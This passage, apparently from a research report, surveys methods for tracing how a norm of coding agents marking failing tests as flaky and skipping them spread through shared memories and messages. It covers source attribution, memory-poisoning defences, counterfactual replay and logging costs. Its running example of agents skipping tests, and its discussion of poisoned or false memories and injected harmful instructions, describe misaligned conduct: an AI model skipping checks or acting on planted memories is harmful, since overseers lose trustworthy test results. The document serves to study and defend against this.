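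Software can trace a text to its sources by comparing them. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) take each sentence a model wrote, find the closest-matching passage in each input document, and pick the document whose passage is closest in meaning. They compare meanings because matching words fails on paraphrase. When they replaced up to three quarters of a text's words at random, the word-based score fell from 1.00 to 0.26, while the meaning-based score fell only to 0.95. Their method chose the right kind of source for 72.5% of sentences on average, but the test was fairly easy because there were only three kinds to choose from (the user's question, a web page or the model's own knowledge).

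Comparing each sentence with every input sentence did worse, at 49.7%. A web page with thousands of sentences nearly always contains one that looks similar by chance, which leads to false matches with long documents. An engineer searching months of channel history for the origin of one line should expect the same problem.

Choosing sources by similarity also misses real ones. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in their conversations and tried recording only the three texts closest in meaning to each memory as its parents. For 13 of the secrets, at least one memory mentioned the secret's topic, but its recorded ancestors did not include the original message.

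### Removing sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sources that caused a model's statement, whether or not they support it, which can include a document that the model misread.

The direct test is to remove one source and see how much less likely the model becomes to write the same words. Suppose B's model, given all three texts, writes "mark them flaky and carry on" with 20% probability. Without the old note, the probability is 19%, without the test log 18%, and without A's message 0.1%. The advice then came from A's message. The test requires access to the model's probabilities. It also measures only the exact wording, so the advice can seem to depend on a source even if the model would have given the same advice in other words without it. To test the advice itself, the engineer has to generate the entry many times without A's message and read the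 results.

This takes at least one run per source. ContextCite saves runs by removing random halves of the context and fitting a regression to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

P is the probability of the original text, and vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed in and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is source i's score. The fit includes a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, which works because only a few sources usually matter. In one example with 98 sources, 32 runs were enough.

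Both methods have trouble when sources repeat each other. Suppose B's context had also held a page from the firm's handbook with the same advice as A's message. Removing either text alone would change nothing, so testing them one at a time would find no effect from either. The same would happen with the six committed agents in the letter game.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, deal with this by adding the sources one after another in every possible order. A source's score is its average contribution at the moment it joins:

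φ(i) = average over all orders of [value once i has joined − value just before]

The value is 1 if the entry contains the advice and 0 if it doesn't. If A's message is added first, it contributes 1 and the handbook page contributes 0. If the page is added first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each source one half.

| What the advice needs | Removing one at a time | Regression, without the penalty | Shapley value |
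|---|---|---|---|
| A's message only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Either text | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both texts together | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

(The scores are for A's message and the handbook page. For simplicity, the regression here predicts the 0-or-1 value directly.)

As the number of copies grows, each copy's regression weight shrinks faster than its Shapley value. If any one of five texts is enough to produce the advice, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 but a regression weight of only 1/16, which the penalty may well reduce to zero. But with two texts, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 whether either is enough or both are necessary. These cases need different repairs, because deleting one text stops the advice only if both are necessary. Removing sources one at a time distinguishes the cases, so the engineer should do this as well as compute Shapley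 values. If a text has a high Shapley value but removing it alone does nothing, the engineer should remove it together with its likely copies.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires rerunning the model on every subset of the sources. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets, and 98 have about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids the reruns by scoring once how well each source supports each point in an answer, then dividing the credit with simple arithmetic. If A's message scores 0.9 for a point and the handbook page scores 0.6, they receive credit of 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. This method is fast because it measures support, so it would miss the influence of a document that the model had misread.

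Published accuracy figures for removal methods may be too high, because benchmarks can leave out questions about facts that appear more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined test questions whose makers had located each answer by masking parts of a page. The makers kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% (11 of 30) of those whose fact was repeated.

### Why databases can trace a merger exactly

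A database can record whether a result needed both of two rows or only one of them, without rerunning the query. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen showed how in 2007 with provenance polynomials, in which each row has a variable. If a result needs rows x and y together, the database multiplies their variables, and the label xy shows that losing either row would remove the result. If either row is enough, the database adds the variables, and the label x + y shows that the result would survive the loss of one row.

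Suppose B's memory process were a database query that required one report of intermittent failures, from the test log (l) or the old note (n), and one recommendation, from A's message (a). Its entry would carry the polynomial

(l + n) × a = la + na

Setting a source's variable to 0 shows what happens without that source. The entry remains without the test log, because the term na is left, but not without A's message, because no term is left. The polynomial keeps its meaning through any number of further queries, because one can substitute it wherever a later result uses B's entry.

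Provenance for a database query is exact because the query follows fixed rules for combining rows. A model that paraphrases freely follows no rules that anyone can write down. It might drop the test log's content, fill a gap from its weights, or rely more or less on A's message once the note is gone. A source can also keep a claim out of the memory. If the context had included a rule against skipping tests, B's process might have left the advice out. A formula built only from plus and times cannot describe a result that appears when a source is removed.

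The engineer could approximate a polynomial by testing every subset of the three sources, which takes eight sets of runs. This becomes impractical beyond ten or so sources. Exact formulas are still useful for the mechanical parts of a memory system, such as removing identical duplicates or copying a field. A firm that did more of its merging mechanically could trace more of its history exactly.

### Following a source through paraphrase and storage

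Removal tests explain one call at a time, while *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that follows a source across many steps and sessions. NeuroTaint works on finished transcripts and stores a label with each memory, so that a later retrieval restores the link to the original source. When an agent does something sensitive, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint looks for traces of the labelled sources in four stages. It checks for a unique marker string planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for a similar meaning to any small piece of the source.

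If it finds nothing, it checks whether the source could have influenced the decision without leaving any text. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and has a model judge whether the agent would have acted anyway. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent but gives weaker evidence, because the judge only predicts what the agent would do.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, a source was supposed to reach the action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms. Fides, the information-flow system described earlier, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, although it is designed to block risky flows rather than explain them.

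For B's entry, NeuroTaint's errors matter more than its averages. Ten of its 13 misses came from repeated paraphrase or delayed reuse of a memory, both of which happen to merged entries over time. Most false alarms came from sources that were only on the same topic or from content the model already knew. Advice about flaky tests is common and well known, so it could cause both kinds of false alarm. NeuroTaint's last check neutralises one source at a time, so it could miss advice that several sources repeat. The scenarios also test only whether a source reached an action, not which of ten blended sources supplied a given sentence.

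### When the records are missing or in doubt

All these methods need the original texts. *SherAgent* (2026) notes that tools that follow connections in a provenance graph stall when one is missing. If only B's store survives, the engineer may still be able to learn who wrote the entry, provided the firm prepared for this.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) hides a signature in the choices a memory system makes. When the system writes a memory, it often has several equally good options for which old entry to update, which to link to, and how to word the new one. MemMark has the model list up to four candidates with a weight for each, then uses a secret key to choose among them without changing any candidate's chance of selection. Each choice can carry a little over one bit on average, so many choices together can carry a 40-bit identifier.

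Zhang and colleagues recovered all 40 bits from a copy of the final store alone. Ordinary signed labels yielded none of the bits, and a wrong key matched 15% of them. When only part of an external log survived, the share of bits recovered was roughly the share of the log that remained, from 8% with a tenth of the log to 90% with nine tenths. Deleting entries did not harm the remaining ones, but the strongest edits to entries' content cut recovery to 47% on average. Question-answering performance fell only slightly.

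"The store alone" includes extra data that MemMark saves beside each memory for checking the choices, so someone who copied only the text of B's entry wouldn't have that evidence. The watermark identifies only the writer, so it couldn't show that the advice came from A or that it was sound.

*The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) aims to recover a text's history from its content, without logs or outside labels. Each agent that revises the text updates a signed, time-stamped chronicle and embeds it in the new version while generating it. That would suit a report that passes from one agent to the next, but B's process combined three texts, so its entry would need to carry three histories. An agent outside the scheme could also break the chain by paraphrasing the text.

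Sometimes an engineer can check a memory without finding its source. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) deals with false memories that a safety step has already happened, which lead the agent to skip it. The system keeps a separate, protected ledger that only the code carrying out actions can write to, and it lets the agent skip a step only if the ledger shows that the step took place.

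The researchers reworded the false memories to avoid suspicious phrases. Without a defence, these memories worked in 98% of trials on GPT-4o and 44% on a smaller Llama model. A filter for suspicious wording gave no protection. With the ledger, all 300 attempts on each of three models failed, and the system never blocked an agent whose claim was true. But it protects only decisions that somebody has connected to it.

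The ledger could check half of B's entry. If an agent marks a test as flaky, the system could require a record that the test had both failed and passed on the same code. This would have stopped C from skipping a test that had only failed, regardless of who first suggested skipping it. The other half, "mark them flaky and carry on", is advice rather than a claim about an event, so no ledger can confirm or refute it.

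### Repairing what grew from a bad source

Suppose the engineer concludes that A's message was the bad source. Deleting it leaves B's entry in place, along with anything C and D have since written from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, set out a procedure:

1. Withdraw the source and every recorded descendant, so that no agent can retrieve them.
2. Rebuild the descendants from the sources that remain, parents before children.
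3. Test each rebuilt memory.
4. Return to service only those that pass and whose rebuilt parents passed too.

Six existing memory systems without such a procedure left 69.8–94.3% of the affected memories available to agents. MemoRepair left none, but that result follows directly from the first step and assumes a complete record of descendants.

Rebuilding a memory after some of its sources are deleted is harder than withdrawing it. MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the memories it classed as repairable in one benchmark and 5.1% in another, and attempting every possible repair raised these figures to just 24.6% and 5.5%. Repairing many of the rest required the deleted text. Ameur and colleagues had better results where the surrounding conversation survived. Removing 1% of messages and all their descendants cut the agent's score on questions it should still have been able to answer from 27.8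 to 13.8, and summarising the affected sessions again brought it back to 27.9. A firm that wants repairable memories should therefore keep the raw texts after merging them.

How much the firm withdraws depends on which list of ancestors it uses. To remove 35 planted secrets from the smaller model's memory, Ameur and colleagues erased 526 items using the full list, which left no trace of the secrets. When they used the short list of closest matches, they erased 56 items, but memories still mentioned the topics of three secrets.

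B's entry is awkward to clean up because it mixes bad advice with something useful about intermittent failures. *memorywire* (2026) tested automatic clean-up on harmful instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate memories, and only wiping the store removed them. It sends such entries to a person. If the engineer has the raw texts, a better option is to rebuild the entry from the test log and the old note, without A's message. Doing this 20 times also serves as a removal test. If the advice keeps coming back, A's message was not needed to produce it, and the engineer should look at the memory process's instructions or the model.

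Agents may also need to redo work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which three memories held the same wrong conclusion at different levels of detail. Deleting all three didn't correct the agent's answer, and one repair method deleted them and then generated the same mistake again. Replaying the affected steps corrected the answer. At the firm, the skipped tests would still need to be run.

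### What a benchmark would have to contain

*MemSecBench* (2026) scores whether a repair removes a poisoned memory's content and preserves the harmless entries, based on the store's contents afterwards rather than the agent's report. It and NeuroTaint's scenarios cover the two ends of the problem, but no benchmark in the survey by Wang and colleagues covers the whole chain, so nobody yet knows how often these methods identify the right source of a merged entry.

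Researchers could test whether blended memories can be traced to their sources by planting advice in a memory system and letting it go through four rounds of merging. Some entries should have one true source, some two sources that repeat each other, some two that matter only in combination, and some none, because the advice comes from the model's weights. Establishing the right answers is difficult because nobody can directly observe which texts a model used. For an entry with six sources, researchers could regenerate the entry 50 times from each of the 64 possible combinations of sources, or 3,200 times in all, and count how often the advice appears. This is feasible for a few hundred entries, and researchers could then use the results to evaluate methods that need less computation.

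The score should include how many true sources each method finds, how many sources it wrongly names, and how often it correctly reports that no source in the records was responsible. It should also rise if the repaired store no longer produces the advice and still answers ordinary questions. A method that lists every ancestor would find all the true sources but fail on the other measures, and an engineer with only a complete log can do roughly the same today.

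## Whether a trail of messages shows that a norm was copied

Even if the engineer traces B's entry to A's message, that doesn't show whether agents skip tests because of it. E had read nothing based on A's tip, so a chart of dates on which the habit seems to pass from A to C, D and E in turn has at least one false link. The dates can't show whether the other links are true.

Exposure to a message is also weak evidence that an agent copied a norm from it. If 85% of the agents that skip tests had read A's message, but so had 85% of all agents, then those who read it were no more likely to skip tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, met this problem in a collection of 24,000 agent safety tests. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful text had reached the agent through a reply from an online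 service, which made such replies look like the most dangerous route. But the collection's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between routes.

### Contagion or similarity

Sociologists have the same difficulty telling whether one person copied another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him, which is contagion. The two may have become friends because both enjoy danger, which is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. Stopping Joey from jumping would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example influenced him.

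Shalizi and Thomas prove that records of who knows whom, and of who did what and when, generally can't separate contagion from homophily if the similarity lies in traits that nobody recorded. Joey's action yesterday is a clue to Joey's traits. Because similar people become friends, Joey's traits are a clue to Ian's, and Ian's traits affect what Ian does today. This connects the two actions even if Ian never noticed what Joey did:

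Joey's action yesterday ← Joey's traits — friendship — Ian's traits → Ian's action today

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the connection. It remains even if researchers account for Ian's earlier behaviour, other traits they recorded, or a third friend.

One-sided friendships are not a reliable test for influence. Some researchers had hoped that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence would make Joey's behaviour predict Ian's better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, and in about 77% of 5,000 simulations the estimates still leaned in that direction. Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, people only copied their neighbours, yet a trait with no effect on anyone's choices came to predict those choices, because copying had made groups of similar people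 choose alike. A habit that spread by message among coding agents could therefore look like something that coding agents are inclined to do anyway.

Agents A to E have the same weights, so they are much more alike than friends are and would respond to the same context with the same probabilities. They also share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate source of false contagion. A firm tends to put agents with the same instructions, tasks and test machines on the same channel. If a slow machine makes tests fail on Monday, several agents may start skipping them that week, in an order that depends only on when each one met a failing test.

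But agents are also easier to study than people. Shalizi and Thomas show that influence becomes measurable if researchers can observe the traits that drive either behaviour or friendships. An agent's traits lie in its weights and context, and a firm can keep a record of both. Complete records of what E had read would rule out A's message as the source of E's norm, as in the earlier search of the provenance graph, but they would not rule out training, including subliminal learning.

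A comparison group is a less demanding check. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study that measured the apparent influence of people who could not have had any, to see how much of it similarity alone would produce. The firm could run a similar check using agents that have the same model, instructions and tasks but no access to the channel. If they take up skipping as fast as the agents with access, the channel probably had little effect.

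### Guessing the source from the network

Suppose the habit did spread by copying from a single agent, but the messages are gone. The engineer knows only which agents could message each other and which of them now have the habit. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, worked out the best guess at which agent started it. In their model, an agent that has heard a rumour never forgets it and passes it along each of its links after a random delay.

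If the network is a tree (it has no loops) and every agent has the same number of contacts, the best guess is the agent from which the rumour could have spread in the most different orders. Shah and Zaman call this number the agent's rumor centrality. For N agents with the habit, it is

R(v) = N! / [T(1) × T(2) × … × T(N)]

where v is the supposed source and T(u) counts agent u together with all the agents that the rumour could reach only through u.

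For example, take five agents with the habit, F to J. G can message F, H and I, and F can also message J. Each agent has three contacts in all, and the remaining contacts don't have the habit. If G is the source, T(G) is 5. T(F) is 2, because J could only have heard from F. The other three values are 1, so

R(G) = (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) / (5 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1) = 12

If F is the source, T(F) is 5 and T(G) is 3, because H and I could only have heard from G. This gives 120/15 = 8 orders.

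| Supposed source | Values of T above 1 | Possible orders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5, 2 | 12 | 43% |
| F | 5, 3 | 8 | 29% |
| H | 5, 4, 2 | 3 | 11% |
| I | 5, 4, 2 | 3 | 11% |
| J | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 7% |

The probabilities assume that all five agents were equally likely to be the source beforehand. G is the most likely source, but the probability that it is the source is below 50%.

Waiting until the habit has spread further doesn't solve this. On a line, where each agent has two contacts, the chance of naming the true source falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/√t after time t. With three contacts each, the chance approaches 25%. With more than three, Shah and Zaman prove only that it stays above zero and ends up no higher than 50%. On some irregular trees whose branches grow slowly, it approaches 100% if the source has enough branches of similar size. On a message board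 that everyone reads, the method does no better than picking an adopter at random, because all adopters have the same position in the network.

The method also yields a source even when there is none. If all five agents had invented the habit separately, G would still rank first, with 43%.

### What times and read records add

One fact about timing can change the answer. Suppose a log shows that F had the habit before G. This rules out G as the source, and also H and I, whose messages could reach F only through G. Of the ten orders that remain, eight start with F and two start with J, so F is now the likely source, with a probability of 80%. If the engineer knows exactly when every agent adopted the habit, and there was only one source, that source is the first adopter.

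A list of suspects also helps, but how much depends on where they are in the network. *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (Dong, Zhang and Tan, 2013) found that the source is hardest to identify when the suspects form one connected group. In the example, if other evidence narrows the list to G and its neighbour F, the probability that G is the source is 12/20, or 60%. If the list is G and J, which can't message each other directly, the probability is 12/14, or 86%.

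Records of what each agent read can show whether a link was ever used, but the times and suspects can't. If D had C's advice in its context before it first skipped a test, D could have copied C, but this isn't certain. An agent may see another's idea and still come up with it independently, as may have happened with the second mailbox in July.

### Replaying without the message

To find out whether C's advice made a difference to D, the engineer can take it away and run D again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should make this kind of test: restore the agent and its environment as they were mid-run, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. They describe four kinds of change, which would apply to D as follows:

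- **Healed history.** The engineer replaces C's advice with the firm's actual rule, which allows agents to skip only tests known to be flaky.
- **Provenance swap.** D sees the same words, but they seem to come from a user or from D's own notes. This tests whether it matters who gave the advice.
- **Placebo.** A message of the same length about something else takes the advice's place. This is better than deleting the advice, because a shorter context could itself change what D does.
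- **Counterfactual injection.** The engineer adds the advice to the context of an agent that never received it, such as E.

Suppose the engineer restores D to its state just before it met the failing test and runs it 200 times with C's advice and 200 times with a placebo. D skips the test in 164 runs with the advice (82%) and in 60 with the placebo (30%). The difference is 52 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44 to 60, so the advice made D more likely to skip the test.

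The reruns show only that, ignoring sampling error, the chance that D would have run the test on the day in question if C had said nothing is between 63% and 85%. Out of every 100 runs with the advice, 82 end in a skipped test. At most 30 of these would have ended that way without the advice, because 30 in 100 placebo runs do, so at least 52 of the 82, or 63%, depended on it. At most 70 of the 82, or 85%, depended on it, because only 70 in 100 placebo runs end without a skipped test. More reruns would make the two rates more precise, but would still give a range rather than a single figure.

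The engineer still needs many runs even if the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that small rounding differences on shared servers can still change the output. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test, in which a step is responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If an agent succeeds in 20% of runs by luck, this test has a 67% chance of blaming a harmless step when it tries five replacements.

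Rerunning from an early step can also mislead the engineer. Suppose D first read a greeting from C, then the advice, and then decided to skip the test. If the engineer reruns D from its reply to the greeting, D also makes the later decision again, so the outcome may well change and make the reply look important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where redoing the choice still clearly changes the outcome. This rule found the right step in a three-step artificial example, but Shah didn't test it on real agents whose failures had known causes. It would also identify only D's decision, so the engineer would still have to swap the message behind that decision for a placebo.

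A rerun also has to start from the state the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position, and saving it removed every difference. An engineer who compared restored copies only with one another would have missed the fault. The final scores never changed, and no language model took part, so it is unclear how much such faults affect agents' behaviour. To compare rates, the engineer needs restored runs to lead to skipped tests about as often as undisturbed runs do, but they don't have to match the original step by step.

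Changing D's history also leaves everything outside that history unchanged. If C had already marked dozens of tests as flaky in a shared file, D would still see those marks after the engineer removed C's advice. The comparison would then measure only the effect of C's words. To include the effect of the marks, the engineer has to start the rerun from a point before C gave the advice or marked the tests.

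### Norms that would have arisen anyway

The placebo runs also help to explain E's behavior. Suppose the engineer runs E 200 times with its real context, which contains no advice from anyone, and it skips the test in 62 runs (31%). D skips it about as often with the placebo, so E's habit can be explained without a hidden message. If agents had a 30% chance of skipping each failing test, about 83% of them would skip at least one of their first five. A single skip can become a habit if the agent notes in its memory that skipping worked.

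The message may therefore explain D's behaviour on a particular day without explaining why the group has the habit. To test this, the engineer has to rerun the whole group from a snapshot taken before A posted its tip. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Share of runs in which at least four of the five agents skip tests | With A's tip | With a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| After two weeks | 88% | 30% |
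| After eight weeks | 97% | 94% |

A's tip made the habit appear several weeks earlier but hardly affected whether it arose. The tip would look like the cause to someone who checked only the second week and irrelevant to someone who checked only the eighth. Deleting it on the first day would have given the firm more time to notice the problem, but a lasting fix would require changing the instructions or the model.

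The snapshot must be early enough, because by the eighth week C and D have the habit in their own memory entries and may go on skipping tests even if the engineer cuts every channel between them. If they did, that wouldn't show that they had never copied the habit. Anagnou and Salge still count a regularity as a norm after the social pressure behind it has gone, if the community maintained it earlier.

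### How well software finds the responsible step

A firm can't rerun its agents several thousand times, leaving out a different message each time, so it needs a shortlist of messages to test. Language models can suggest one, and researchers test how well they do this on failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model reads the transcript and names the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

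Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs published in 2025, established the task. The best method at the time named the right step in only about 14% of runs, according to Shah. Models have since improved a lot. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted five commercial models, which found the right step in 43–52% of the short runs and 25–39% of the long ones.

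The first three rows below come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), whose software traces handovers and repeated details back from the final result to select the steps a model should examine. The last row comes from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), whose software checks how each agent used the information it received.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
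| 126 short runs from Who&When | 9 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 52% |
| 58 long runs from Who&When | 52 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66% | 33% |
| 1,140 very long runs | 156 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52% | 24% |
| 811 runs with a planted error | about 8 (whole collection) | Jev | 84% | 81% |

The very long runs, from *LongRCA Bench* (2026), are the closest to what the engineer has. Their failures arose naturally, and people reviewed them in full. The software succeeded in only 36% of these runs, even when an answer within five steps of the right one counted. It also had less help, since Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task in the Who&When runs but not in these. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores may already be somewhat out of date.

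The 81% is for runs from *Who&When Pro*, whose makers replay the start of a successful run exactly, insert one error, and keep the run only if it then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives better evidence of the cause than a person's reading of a transcript, but short runs with one inserted error are easier to diagnose. They can also contain accidental clues. In 636 of the 811 runs, a progress log showed which step the makers had altered, so Guo and colleagues had to remove the log before testing. On the long natural runs from Who&When, their software found the right step only 31% of the time.

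Guo and colleagues also tested giving the model a lineage graph, which shows which steps drew on which, and found mixed effects. Adding a judgement of whether each agent had used its source correctly raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over the graph alone.

Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the tests. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to scoring against a single correct label, because experts can reasonably blame different steps, and instead collects several experts' answers and reasons. The problem would be worse for tracing a norm, because these benchmarks assume one decisive error in one failed run, whereas a norm may develop over hundreds of runs, most of them successful. If a model reads the firm's logs and names A's tip as the origin, the engineer should treat that as a suggestion about which message to remove first.

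### What would count as proof

To show that D copied the habit from C, the engineer would need a record that the advice was in D's context before D first skipped a test. The engineer would also need reruns in which D skips tests much more often with the advice than with a placebo, and rarely without the advice. With the numbers above, the evidence of copying is good but not conclusive, because D skips the test in 30% of the placebo runs.

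A distinctive detail can provide much stronger evidence of copying. Suppose C told D to mark such tests "amber-7", a label that C had made up. D uses the label in half of its runs with the advice and in none of 1,000 runs without it, so the true rate without the advice is very probably below 0.3%. By the same reasoning as before, at least 99% of D's uses of the label depended on the advice. The engineer has to measure the rate without the advice on D's own model, with D's instructions, because agents with the same weights may invent the same odd phrase. Even then, the comparison shows only that D copied the label, because D might have skipped the tests without C's advice.

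If the original message has no such detail, the engineer can add one to the reruns and see where it turns up. This shows what D tends to do with advice of this kind, but not what it did when it received the original message.

To show that the habit came from A, the engineer would have to repeat this for every step of the chain, from A's tip to B's entry, from the entry to C, and from C to D. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being copying, the chance that all three are is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

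## What it costs to keep and read the records, and who may see them

To rerun the three steps from A's tip to D's skipped tests, the engineer needs the exact context each agent had at the time. The firm will have those contexts only if it began saving them weeks before anyone noticed a problem. Hashing and signing records costs very little, storing the full text costs much more, and reading it costs the most. The records also contain customers' personal data and company secrets, so someone has to decide how long to keep them and who may see them.

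### 48 microseconds and 512 bytes

The flight recorder takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. Detailed results from Bindschaedler and colleagues show that both figures are totals, which include the time and storage needed to record the event itself, although they describe the figures as what their system adds. Shah and Kathrotia cite both figures as the overhead of a hash-chained action log.

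| What the recorder does | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plain log | 20.3 | 272 |
| Writes a structured record with eight fields | 6.0 | 476 |
| Also adds a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 |
| Also adds Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 |
| Also signs anchors for publication | 47.6 | 512 |

The full recorder takes about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more per event than a plain log. Most of the extra bytes hold the structured fields that made the log easier to search, and the chain and trees account for only 36. About one event in a hundred takes far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then closes a batch and signs its anchor.

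Shah and Kathrotia's own recorder, which also covers memory writes and compaction, produced records averaging 524 bytes. Seven of its eight kinds of record took 12 to 22 microseconds, while compaction took 82 microseconds because the recorder compares the identifiers in the text before and after. Both teams measured mostly artificial events, so a busy server may well be slower, but a call to a large model usually takes seconds. Checks that examine the text take longer. In one system that Shah and Kathrotia cite, scanning each action before it ran took 8.3 milliseconds, and checking whether a summary kept the user's constraints takes an extra model call.

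Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's reasoning out of the 512 bytes because it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. This is a serious omission for tracing norms, since the recorded reasoning of an agent in July was the best evidence that it had thought of its inbox independently.

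### A million agents for one day

Suppose a company runs a million agents, and each produces 1,000 events a day. Recording these billion events takes 48,000 seconds of processor time, or about 13 hours, so a single core could do it within the day. The records take up 512 gigabytes, compared with 272 for a plain log.

If every agent published its own anchor every 100 events, the company would pay for ten million anchors a day, or about $23,000 at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues project for a low-cost blockchain. If it instead combined the latest hashes from all its agents in one Merkle tree and published only the root every ten seconds, it would pay for 8,640 anchors a day, or about $20. Each proof would then need about 20 more hashes, or 640 bytes.

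If a context holds 400 kilobytes of text, roughly 100,000 tokens, saving a full copy with every event takes 400 terabytes of storage a day, nearly 800 times as much as the records.

Even this costs much less than reading the records. At the July investigation's price of roughly $300 per transcript, reading one day's million transcripts would cost $300 million. These transcripts would be shorter than many of July's, but even at a hundredth of the price, reading them would cost $3 million a day. The company can therefore afford to store far more than it can afford to read, so investigators must be able to use the records to find the small part worth reading.

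### Storing less, and what an investigator loses

Most of those 400 terabytes are repetition, because each context is usually the previous one plus the latest result. The company can store each piece of text once, under its hash, and have each record point to it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend such pointers instead of copies. If an average event adds 2 kilobytes of new text, a day's text shrinks from 400 terabytes to 2. Each record also needs the hashes of the previous context and the new piece, which add 64 gigabytes a day.

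Storing each shared piece only once loses no information as long as the harness also records what compaction removed and the order in which the harness put the pieces together. Losing a shared piece, such as the standard instructions, would leave a gap in every context that used it, so the company should keep several copies of the most common pieces.

Screenshots are harder to shrink. Agents that operate a desktop or a website take images as input, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. The harness can't retake an old screenshot because the screen has changed. Saving only cropped regions, or the differences between frames, reduces the size but may discard the detail that influenced the agent.

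Software that traces computer break-ins can shrink its logs by dropping temporary files that only one program used, since no influence could have passed through them to another program. A company could do the same with notes that no other agent or later session read. But a private note can show that an agent had an idea before it saw it elsewhere, so dropping the note would remove evidence that the agent came up with it independently.

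**Sampling.** Keeping the text of only some runs works well for measuring how common a habit is. With a random tenth of a million agents, the company could estimate the share that skips tests to within about a tenth of a percentage point if the true share is near 1%. Tracing the habit is another matter. To follow it from A to D, the engineer needs the text from four runs: A's, the run of B's memory process, C's and D's. If the company keeps each run with probability p, the chance that it kept all four is

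p × p × p × p

which is one in 10,000 for a 10% sample and still only 66% for a 90% sample. Shah and Kathrotia cite a related result, in which a system that restricts access to memories according to their sources had to record 75–90% of the lineage before it blocked the leaks that researchers measured.

A company that has to sample should therefore keep every run from a tenth of its groups rather than a tenth of the runs from every group. It then has a 10% chance of holding a complete record of any particular group, and a 65% chance of holding at least one complete record if the same habit arises separately in ten groups. Keeping only the runs that a monitor flags is riskier, as the investigators found in July when OpenAI first gave them transcripts selected for signs of the break-in.

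**Tiered retention.** The company could also keep different material for different periods. Suppose it keeps all new text for 30 days, all records for a year, and the text behind each memory entry for as long as the entry exists. Shah and Kathrotia consider this last rule necessary, because otherwise the links between sessions lead nowhere. If 5% of new text feeds into memories that last a year, the total comes to about 300 terabytes:

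- 60 terabytes of recent text
- 210 terabytes of records and pointers
- about 34 terabytes of older text behind memories

That is less data than one day of full contexts. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing it costs about $6,000 a month, compared with $2.9 million a month for a year of full contexts.

If the engineer started looking after three months, A's message would still exist, because B's entry came from it. C's advice to D would be gone unless D had saved it in memory. The records would show that C sent D something and when, but not the content, and the engineer could no longer rerun D with and without the advice. If somebody had a copy of the message, the recorded hash could confirm that the copy was genuine.

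It would also be harder to show that A was the first agent to suggest skipping tests, because the retention rule deletes text that didn't end up in a memory, including most of what A had read before posting its tip. Losing intermediate material hurts other investigations too. In a study of faulty security repairs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, judges trying to locate the original mistake agreed least when the record contained only the final file.

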